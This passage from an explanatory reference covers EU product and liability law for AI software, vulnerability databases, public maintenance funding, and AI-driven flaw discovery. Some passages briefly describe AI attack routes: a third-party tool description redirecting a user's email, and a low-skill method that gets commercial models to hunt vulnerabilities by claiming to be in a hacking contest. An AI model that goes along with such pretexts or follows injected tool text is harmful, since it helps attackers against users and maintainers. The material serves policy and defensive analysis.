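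The server software must also come from the manufacturer or someone working under its responsibility. If the phone assistant uses another company's model through that company's ordinary online service, recital 12 suggests that the model service is not part of the product. The same probably applies to an MCP server that an unrelated company runs on its own machines. The manufacturer must still consider the risks of connecting to it.

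Online services may have security duties under another law. Recital 12 refers to Directive 2022/2555 (NIS 2), which applies to cloud providers of at least medium size. NIS 2 covers how a provider manages its risks, including those from suppliers, so it doesn't entitle customers to a product with a CE marking and a guaranteed support period. A small company with an AI website could fall outside both laws.

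### What the Commission's guidance settled

Some of these boundaries depend on interpretation, so the Act required the Commission to publish guidance. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission published questions and answers in December 2025 and draft guidance on 3 March 2026, then adopted the final version on 27 July. Manufacturers' reporting duties began less than seven weeks later.

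Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists the main questions the guidance addresses: which software is in scope, what counts as a substantial modification, how long support must last, and how the Act fits with other EU laws. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reported that the guidance confirms freely available software is generally out of scope unless somebody markets it as part of a commercial activity. This repeats the Act's basic test, so a start-up with both free and paid editions still has to apply it to its own business.

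Substantial modification is especially important for AI products because their makers change them often. According to Recital 39 of the Act, a security fix normally doesn't count as one, but a new feature, such as a new way for users to enter data, can if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it raises the risk. An assistant released in 2026 could therefore become subject to the full Act in 2028 if its maker adds a tool that reads email.

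The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) welcomed changes that made routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy compliance work. The coalition, which had asked for changes during the April consultation, represents industry, so its approval doesn't show that the open-source foundations are satisfied too. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, although market authorities are expected to follow its interpretation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

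### Who compensates an injured person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Article 4(1) expressly counts software as a product. A person whose data a faulty assistant has destroyed can therefore seek compensation under the directive, which fines under the Cyber Resilience Act do not provide.

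Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive covers software that people use only online. Recital 13, as reproduced in the law collection Lexaris, says the Directive applies whether software is on a device or in the cloud. It also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. So a company with an AI website may have no product duties under the Act but still have to compensate its users under the Directive.

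Article 2(2) excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer is not liable under the Directive for a free library. But a company that builds the library into its product is liable under Article 8(1) for damage that the defective library causes. The licence's "AS IS" clause may protect the volunteer against claims by the company, but the company can't use it against an injured customer, because Article 15 bars contracts that limit this liability.

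Article 11 normally exempts a manufacturer from liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that passed a malicious gateway release on to its customers in an automatic update could not escape liability by showing that the original product had no malicious code. Under Article 13(1), it also could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

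Liability is less certain for add-ons. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's connection to its product. It probably did so for a tool in its own directory, but probably not for an unknown MCP server that the user found elsewhere. Even if it did neither, Article 7 requires courts to consider how other products might foreseeably affect the manufacturer's own. A host that lets a third party's tool description redirect a user's email could therefore be defective itself.

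Most customers would find it difficult to prove a defect in an AI system. Under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the customer presents a plausible claim. Article 10 lets the court presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help the customer win. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for an ordinary coding mistake such as the one in redis-py, which a user had described publicly three days before the leak.

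The Directive's main weakness for the cases in this reference is that it covers only a few kinds of damage. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not data or property used only for work. The ChatGPT leak showed people's details to strangers but destroyed nothing, and the thefts of AI account keys mainly cost businesses money. Neither kind of harm would normally qualify by itself. People whose personal data leaks can still use the GDPR. Italy fined OpenAI under that law, though a court later annulled the decision.

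### Which countries are ready

The Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the Directive.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law. Twelve more states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

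Germany has since updated its product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a political press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the law had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Other states may also have finished updating their laws since August.

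In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a company. The courts must interpret the old national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may still be unable to treat an online AI service as a product. National laws will also differ in some ways after every state has implemented the Directive. Finland, for example, will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, according to Reed Smith.

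### Written agreements under the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 25(4) requires a company that sells such a system to make a written agreement with each supplier of tools or components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act.

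The same paragraph exempts suppliers that make their tools or components public under a free and open-source licence. Without the exemption, a company would need an agreement with every volunteer whose package it used, and few volunteers would sign one. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Recital 103, the open-source exceptions also do not cover components that earn their suppliers money, except in dealings between microenterprises.

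The company's duties stay the same even if its supplier is exempt. The company still has to show that the whole system is accurate, robust and secure, and if it uses a volunteer's library, it has to assess that library from the public code. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces duplication with the AI Act. A high-risk AI product satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity rules if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its EU declaration shows the necessary level of protection.

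The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025, which led to the 2026 amendments, set later deadlines of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

### One assistant with three flaws

Suppose a company starts selling an AI assistant for home computers in January 2028. The assistant contains a volunteer's library that moves files, a foundation's protocol code that connects tools, and a gateway from a start-up with 20 employees. The start-up publishes the gateway under an open-source licence and also sells a paid edition. A customer, Marta, uses the assistant to organise her family photos and private letters, and a flaw in each component harms her.

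| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, if the company also sells the assistant for ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Check and repair all three components, tell their makers, report attacks, warn users | Compensate Marta for destroyed files, whichever component failed | Meet the high-risk rules; sign an agreement with the start-up |
| Volunteer | Nothing | Nothing | No agreement needed |
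| Foundation | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report in some cases; no fines | Nothing, if it supplies the code non-commercially | No agreement needed |
| Start-up | A manufacturer's duties for the gateway; no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline | Compensate Marta for files that a flaw in the gateway destroyed | Sign an agreement, because it earns money from the gateway |

The volunteer's library has a bug that makes the assistant overwrite some of the photos. The company has to compensate Marta, repair the library in its product and send the volunteer its fix. It may also have to report the bug as a severe incident, because the bug destroyed data that matters to users. It doesn't have to report an exploited vulnerability, because no attacker was involved. The volunteer can ignore the fix without breaking any of the three laws.

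An attacker then uses the protocol code to start a program that encrypts the rest of the photos. The foundation might reply, as MCP's defenders did, that its code is supposed to start programs and that the company should have controlled which ones. Marta doesn't have to settle that argument, because the company is liable whether the component was defective or the company used a sound component unsafely. The company must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attack. If the foundation helps develop the code and learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in it, the foundation must report that too.

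Finally, someone breaks in through a flaw in the gateway, copies Marta's letters and deletes the originals. She can claim compensation for the deletion from the company or the start-up, and either may have to pay the full amount. For the copying alone, she would have to claim under the GDPR. If the company pays Marta, it can normally recover the money from the start-up. Under Article 12(2) of the Product Liability Directive, it cannot do so if the start-up was a micro or small enterprise when it marketed the gateway and the company agreed by contract to give up its claim. A start-up with 20 employees counts as a small enterprise if its finances are also below the EU's limits.

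If Marta's employer had bought the assistant and lost only business files, neither she nor her employer could claim under the Directive. The employer would have to rely on its contract with the company or on national law. A contract between businesses may limit the company's liability much more than a consumer contract could.

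## Public programmes: vulnerability records, procurement and paid maintenance

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check and repair the components they use. They can do this only if somebody keeps a record of known flaws, and repairs come faster if maintainers have time to make them. Governments can help with both. The United States funds the main catalogue of vulnerabilities, and for a time its agencies could buy software only from companies that vouched for how they had developed it. Germany pays maintainers directly. Since 2025 the US government has scaled back its efforts, and the EU has begun planning its own programmes.

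### How a flaw gets a CVE number

When somebody reports a flaw, a CVE Numbering Authority decides whether to give it a CVE identifier. Hundreds of organisations have this role, including software makers, security companies and national agencies. GitHub, for example, assigns CVEs to open-source projects that request them through its site. The authority publishes a record with the identifier, a description of the flaw and usually the affected versions, and can add a severity score. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with CISA.

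On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment, so the service continued. But companies around the world had seen that the numbering of vulnerabilities depended on a single contract with one government.

Europe now has two systems that could reduce the impact of such a failure. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It combines records from several sources and gives each flaw a European number alongside its CVE number. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, set up GCVE, in which approved organisations issue identifiers without a central office. Both still rely heavily on CVE records, so neither could fully replace the American programme at short notice. Extra numbering systems also complicate scanning, because scanners have to match identifiers that refer to the same flaw.

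### What NIST adds to a record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every CVE into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Until April 2026 its analysts tried to "enrich" each entry with details such as a severity score and the affected software configurations (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). The analysts use standard product names, so a program can compare an entry with a company's inventory.

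This method can no longer keep up with the number of reported flaws. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST enriched almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in the National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritises three groups. Two are flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses, according to SC Media's *NIST overhauls National Vulnerability Database operations amidst record CVE growth*. SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* names the third, flaws in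 critical software, which NIST defines by what a program does, such as controlling access to data. All other new entries still appear, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog contained no exploited flaws, because NIST had always handled those first.

NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but the numbering authority may be the company that made the faulty software. Meta scored the flaw in its Llama Stack much lower than the security company Snyk did. For a similar new flaw, the maker's score could be the only one in the NVD.

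The main objection to the policy is that a flaw can be serious for the people who run the software without mattering much to the US government. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some dangerous flaws and lets anyone request an analysis by email, but this helps only if someone has already realised that the flaw is important. Still, submissions are growing so fast that NIST had to prioritise, and starting with exploited flaws is sensible.

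### What a scanner misses

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the inference server inside the retailer's chatbot. The chatbot vendor's scanner checks each name and version in the SBOM against vulnerability records. Whether it finds the flaw depends on how much the flaw's record contains.

| State of the record | Result in a scanner that relies on the NVD |
|---|---|
| Affected versions and score present | The scanner warns the firm and ranks the flaw by severity |
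| Score missing | The scanner finds the flaw, but a rule such as "stop any release with a flaw rated 7 or higher" has no number to work with |
| Affected versions missing | The scanner can't tell whether the firm's version is affected, so it may give no warning |
| No CVE yet | The scanner has nothing to find |

The redis-py bug had no CVE record yet when it exposed ChatGPT users' data. A record that contains little more than a description can delay a repair much as a missing one can, and attackers can also read the description.

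Other databases fill many of the gaps. OSV, which covers open-source packages, lists exact package versions, as it did for the vLLM flaw that Oligo reported. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* assures customers that the security company's scanner uses its own database and doesn't depend on the NVD for scores or checks. Tenable has a product to sell, but a firm that pays for such a service probably loses little from NIST's new policy. A firm that uses a free scanner should find out which databases the scanner reads.

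Tenable's willingness to pay for its own analysis is also fair evidence that enriched records are useful, although the attacks they prevent are hard to count. For AI systems, missing CVEs are a bigger problem than unenriched ones. The flaw that Oligo reported in SGLang had no CVE, and neither did the four that Glow found in abandoned MCP servers, so more analysts at NIST would not have helped the users of either.

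### The rise and fall of the federal attestation

A government can also set conditions when it buys software. In late 2020 investigators discovered that spies had placed malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many US agencies used. In May 2021 President Biden responded with an executive order on software security, and NIST wrote a set of recommended practices, the Secure Software Development Framework. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to use only software whose producers attested that they followed some of these practices.

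CISA turned the requirement into a standard form in 2024. A company officer had to sign a statement that the company kept its build environments separate and protected, scanned its code for vulnerabilities, and made an effort to track where its components came from. Completing the form would have given LiteLLM a reason to check its pipeline, which in March 2026 let a vulnerability scanner read the credentials for publishing releases. Agencies did not need a form for open-source software they downloaded for free, so the burden fell on companies selling finished products, much as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act.

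In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered officials to write the attestation into the general rules for federal purchasing. President Trump dropped that plan in June 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the whole requirement. OMB rescinded the memoranda behind the requirement on 23 January 2026.

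Agencies may still use the form and may decide whether to ask for an SBOM, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The law firm expects this to create more uncertainty for sellers. A start-up that offers the same chatbot to five agencies could now receive five different questionnaires.

OMB's memorandum, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real security investment. Lipner, who heads the software security industry body SAFECode, disputes that the process was burdensome. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would meet the requirements almost automatically. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the attestation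 form covered too few of NIST's practices.

Lipner's reply is convincing for large software companies but less so for a young AI company, which may have no mature programme. But that is the kind of supplier an agency most needs to ask. OMB has a point with "unproven", because the standard form is only a signed promise and was compulsory for less than two years, which is too short to tell whether it prevented any break-ins.

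The new policy may have one advantage for buyers of AI. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes it as a move towards requirements that each agency tailors to its needs. An agency buying an AI agent could ask who trained the model, which add-ons the agent loads and what they are allowed to do. The standard form did not include these questions. But agencies with little expertise may ask for less than the form required.

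### CISA's advice to open-source projects and AI developers

CISA never had the power to regulate open-source projects, so its programme for them relied on persuasion and collaboration. Its 2023 roadmap presented the government as one member of the open-source community. The most practical result was a set of security principles for package registries, which CISA developed with that community. The principles describe several levels of protection, so a registry with little money can start with basics such as stronger logins for publishers and add more later. Five registries, including PyPI and npm, announced measures in line with them.

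Cable and Black, who led CISA's open-source work at the time, applied this experience to AI in 2024 in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. They advised sites that distribute models, weights or training data to adopt the registry principles, and asked the makers of AI tools to build in ways of tracing what a system contains. They also repeated CISA's general position that every company that profits from open-source software should help maintain it.

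Cable and Black's advice on models starts from what the deployer wants. A criminal who uses a model to attack other people's computers will remove any protection that gets in the way, but a hospital or power company wants flaws in its model fixed, so it is likely to keep the protections the developer builds in. Cable and Black thought the public debate had focused too much on criminals. They recommended that developers train models on public data or in a way that others can verify, which would help outsiders look for backdoors. In their view, a developer that publishes a model's weights but not its data must take responsibility for making the outputs safe, because users have few ways to check the model themselves.

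The registry principles could protect many people at low cost, but stores can ignore them. ClawHub opened after their publication with hardly any checks on publishers. A binding rule would have prevented that, but it would also have applied to non-profit registries that rely on volunteers and donations. A voluntary list with an inexpensive first step is probably better for those registries.

About a third of CISA's staff left in 2025 as the Trump administration reduced the federal workforce. The agency still publishes the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which matters more now that NIST uses it to set priorities.

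### Germany pays maintainers

Volunteers need time to repair code, which better records don't give them. Germany created the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for this work, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a subsidiary of the federal innovation agency SPRIND, now runs it. The fund signs contracts for specific maintenance and security work on software that many other programs depend on, rather than giving donations.

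Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) describes the fund's first round. Staff talked to open-source communities, read existing research and consulted five outside experts. From more than 50 suitable projects they picked nine, including curl, which transfers data in phones, cars and many applications, and OpenSSH, which handles remote logins. They agreed on the work with the developers and signed six-month contracts worth about €200,000 each. The fund hired contractors in several countries, including Canada and the United States, which it considered necessary because much of the software Germany relies on comes from elsewhere.

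Developers can now apply to the Sovereign Tech Agency for funding at any time. According to *Sovereign Tech Fund*, an entry in Kindora's grant directory, the minimum is €50,000, and prototypes and end-user applications have low priority. The agency's reviewers check whether the plan is realistic and whether the applicants know the technology. The agency's *Applications Open* says applicants must either be a recognised part of the project's community or have the endorsement of that community or the maintainer. This requirement keeps out strangers but not a patient attacker such as "Jia Tan" of XZ Utils, who would have met it by early 2024.

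The Sovereign Tech Fund had €11.5 million to spend in 2023. According to heise online's *Budget 2025*, the government planned €15 million for 2025, and parliament's budget committee voted to add almost €3.4 million. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) puts the total at more than €24.6 million for over 60 projects. *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026) reports that the agency agreed in December 2026 to provide €464,160 for the operating system FreeBSD.

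### What the money achieved

The evidence on results comes mainly from the pilot. Interviewers from outside the programme team spoke to people from six of the nine projects. Most of these projects had used the money to speed up urgent work. One set up a team across all time zones to respond to failures day and night, so it no longer relied only on volunteers. Another paid junior developers to learn maintenance while the senior ones continued unpaid. Both changes make a project less dependent on one or two overworked people.

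Recipients also had complaints. None could charge their usual commercial rate, some worked for 30 percent less, and one called the time sheets "a pain".

Numbers can't show how widely open-source software is used, because projects rarely track their users and a single download of curl may end up in millions of phones. The fund argues from this that numbers can't capture success, but it could record how long a project takes to fix reported flaws before and after an award, or how many people can publish a release. Without such figures, the case for the fund rests on six voluntary interviews with people who had just received money from it. Their accounts are believable, but they do not show that the software became safer than it would have been anyway. One participant said that without the contract the project would have done the same work, only more slowly and less ambitiously.

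### Has any AI project received this money?

The fund helps AI systems mostly by supporting general software. The Wikipedia article *Sovereign Tech Agency* lists awards by project, and several of those projects matter to anyone who builds a chatbot.

| Project | Award | Connection to AI systems |
|---|---:|---|
| PyPI | €1,056,672 | Distributes most AI software written in Python |
| Log4j | €596,160 | Keeps logs for Java programs, including many that run alongside AI models |
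| Reproducible Builds | €353,430 | Helps outsiders check that a program matches its source code |
| OpenBLAS | €263,000 | Performs the matrix arithmetic in many scientific and machine-learning programs |

The same list has no entry for MCP, PyTorch, Ray, redis-py, SGLang or vLLM. It may be incomplete, but there is no public sign that the fund has paid for work on an AI framework or agent protocol.

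There are good reasons to leave some of them out. Anyscale and LiteLLM have paying customers, and large technology companies support PyTorch and MCP. Public money for their security work would partly subsidise firms that can afford it. The argument is weaker for a component that many companies use but none feels obliged to maintain. SGLang may be an example, since its maintainers left reports of serious flaws unanswered. Nobody has established whether they lacked time, so money might not have helped. But a small contract to replace pickle throughout the code would have fitted the fund's purpose well.

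### Crowding out companies and favouring famous names

Economists would expect public money to replace some private money. If Germany pays for curl, a car maker that uses curl has less reason to pay for it. The pilot evaluation partly addresses this concern. Recipients said that company contracts usually pay for particular features, while the fund let them work on the software's internal structure and on security that most users never notice. If companies were not buying that work, public money could not replace their spending on it.

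The FreeBSD award fits this answer less well, because it is meant to improve how the system handles important business workloads, which businesses might well pay for themselves. Six interviews also can't show what companies would have done without the fund. The evaluation called for more private money and mentioned plans for matched funding, in which a company would pay part of the cost. Matched funding would be the most direct protection against crowding out.

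Critics can also object that the recipients include OpenSSH, curl and WireGuard, which are among the best-known open-source projects in the world. The team chose the pilot projects through experts and personal contacts and already knew some of the developers, and this kind of search tends to find famous projects. One reply is that these projects are famous partly because so much depends on them, and a serious flaw in OpenSSH would affect far more people than one in an obscure library.

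But important packages are not always well known. Few people outside the Linux world had heard of XZ Utils before the backdoor. Open applications help a little, though an overworked maintainer may not have time to write one. Dependency data would be a better guide. For instance, an agency could use Cesarano and Monperrus's map of transitive dependencies to find small packages that many AI projects share, then approach their maintainers.

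### The plan for a European fund

Germany's example led to calls for an EU-wide fund. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* asked for at least €350 million from the EU's next seven-year budget, or about €50 million a year. The EU spends an estimated €264 billion a year on IT, mostly on proprietary products, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), a statement by the free-software association FSFE. GitHub admitted that its proposed sum would not cover the need. It hoped the money would attract contributions from industry and national governments, according to Neowin's *Europe considers a massive fund to fix open source software's silent crisis*.

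The proposal is based on a feasibility study that OFE, a think tank for open technology, wrote with researchers from the Fraunhofer institute and the European University Institute. GitHub helped to pay for the study, and the German agency's staff commented on it. Both have an interest in the result, because GitHub's owner, Microsoft, would gain from publicly funded maintenance of code that its products use, and the German agency was a natural candidate to run the fund. The study's support for a fund is therefore not independent evidence, though the study may still be right.

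The Next Web's *The EU’s €2T budget overlooks a key tech pillar* (2025) pointed out that the European Commission's budget proposal of July 2025 did not mention open source. A year later, the Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) announced an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support the upkeep and security of essential components. ENISA would help list the open-source dependencies that leave Europe most exposed. The instrument would also let Europe fork a project, which means continuing the code under new maintainers. This could be useful for software like the abandoned MCP servers.

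The strategy gives no budget for the instrument. The Commission concedes that its €800 million for open source in the current budget period is not focused on long-term maintenance. Much of its AI funding goes to new models. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) list €50 million from its research programme for open AI models and another €20 million for OpenEuroLLM, a project to build models in all the EU's official languages. The strategy also names frameworks for AI agents as an area for development. If the EU funds new frameworks but not their maintenance, it will add to the code that somebody has to maintain later.

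FSFE objects that the strategy needs binding rules and long-term funding to succeed, and has neither yet. The record of an older EU programme, Next Generation Internet, supports this concern. It has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects since 2018, and its current projects end by 2027. A study for the Commission found that 74 percent of projects continued after their first grant, but only 32 percent had secured new or additional funding. The Open Source Initiative had asked the EU to continue this programme and create a separate fund for maintenance, according to its *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*.

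For now there is a pilot, which the Dutch government's *EDIC Digital Commons launches first projects* (Digital Government, 2026) reported in March was under way. The German agency runs it and shares the cost with the EU. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026), open until 30 November 2026, asked developers anywhere in the world to name up to three important projects and describe their problems. Naming a project was not an application for funding and did not guarantee any. Developers can only name software they have heard of, so the ENISA list will be important for finding the rest.

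The plan to pay maintainers is separate from a much larger, similarly named fund that would invest in companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, reports that Brussels is considering the larger fund to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology.

The Commission intends to judge the maintenance instrument by the share of listed dependencies that receive support. This would show whether money reaches obscure projects as well as well-known ones, but not whether the supported projects fix flaws faster. The Commission could measure that by comparing the dates of private reports with the dates of corrected releases.

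## Flaws found by AI: who sorts, fixes and pays

The German and EU programmes pay for repairs, and far more repairs are needed now that AI models have become good at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers can't check and fix flaws as fast as models find them. By November 2026, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

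### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes and other projects, divides the work into four stages.

| Stage | What it involves | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searching the code for a possible flaw | AI companies, researchers, maintainers and attackers |
| Checking | Reproducing the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability and how serious | Maintainers, sometimes with hired security firms |
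| Fixing | Writing, testing and releasing a patch | The maintainers of the affected code |
| Installing | Updating products and running systems | Integrators and deployers |

AI has sped up the first stage most. The CNCF describes a method that needs hardly any skill. The user asks an AI agent to list the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then goes through them one at a time, telling the agent that the user is in a hacking contest and needs to find a vulnerability. Ordinary commercial models are good enough for this. They also make it easy to produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

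A maintainer needs one to eight hours to review a report, according to *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from the CNCF and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A batch of 45 reports would therefore take 45 to 360 hours to review, even if all of them were wrong.

Much of that time goes on deciding whether a real bug is also a security problem. That depends on whether the bug gives an attacker any new power, as it did in the dispute over Ray. The CNCF advises projects to publish a threat model, a document that explains which attacks the software should withstand and which it doesn't try to stop. People who scan the code can then give the document to their AI tool and discard irrelevant findings instead of sending them to a maintainer.

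### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already tested whether machines could also do some of the later work. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven finalist teams built systems that had to find flaws, prove they could trigger them and write patches without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, so the judges knew what there was to find.

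The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

That is very little for security work, but it leaves out the time maintainers had to spend reviewing the patches for the real flaws. A competition can test whether a patch stops a known attack and keeps the program working, but it can't easily test whether the project's developers would want to maintain that code for years.

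The finalists released their systems as open source. Aniszczyk and colleagues report that anyone can use them and that a project called OSS-CRS now develops them further. The systems combine language models with older scanning tools, so an open-source project can benefit from them without access to the most advanced models.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because attackers could have used it to break into systems. The company gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

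For the open-source projects, six outside security firms reproduce the possible flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other reports without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. The November figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026).

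| Open-source results | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled in these five months, but the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may miss patches that projects release without announcing them. Anthropic admitted in May that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched.

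Work was also piling up before it reached the maintainers. By November the six firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, and many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

Repairs went much faster when organizations scanned their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used a less capable Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Firefox is also open source, so the delays elsewhere probably have less to do with open source than with whether a project has paid staff ready to make repairs.

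### What critics make of the figures

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts far fewer repairs, with only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger hides which project a flaw belongs to until the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can't check the dashboard's figure of 629. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had similarly called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

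VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings, which makes the programme look worse than it is. The 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers are a fairer comparison, because maintainers can't be blamed for not patching a flaw nobody has told them about.

VulnCheck also linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The count doesn't show whether most of the flaws were unimportant or users installed the fixes before anyone attacked.

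Its doubts about Anthropic's accuracy rate are better founded. Anthropic reports that 94 percent of the reviewed findings were valid, but that figure includes real bugs somebody had already reported and bugs maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

Duplicate reports are common because several companies are scanning the same important projects. One of these companies, AISLE, uses AI to find and repair security flaws. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published 12 vulnerabilities at once, all found by AISLE. Five of the official fixes used patches that AISLE had proposed.

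OpenSSL is one of the most closely examined open-source projects, so this was strong early evidence that AI could find flaws that experts had missed. The number of reports was also manageable, and some came with usable patches. In another case, VulnCheck found that AISLE had reported an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. The second report only created extra work for the maintainers.

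### How curl's maintainers coped

curl, the data-transfer program that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund supported, shows how the work changed over two years. In September 2025 the project received three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explained that a team of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour, then spent anything from hours to days on checking. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

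Many of the bad reports at that time were "AI slop", text that a model had invented and nobody had checked. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of the reports were slop and that only about 5 percent of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. curl paid rewards for valid reports, which also gave people a reason to submit invalid ones in the hope of being paid. It stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

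The reports then became much better and so harder to dismiss. The curl release of mid-October 2026 fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in his 16 October newsletter that he had also prepared 55 separate patches for three older versions. About ten new reports a day arrived over the following days, he wrote a week later.

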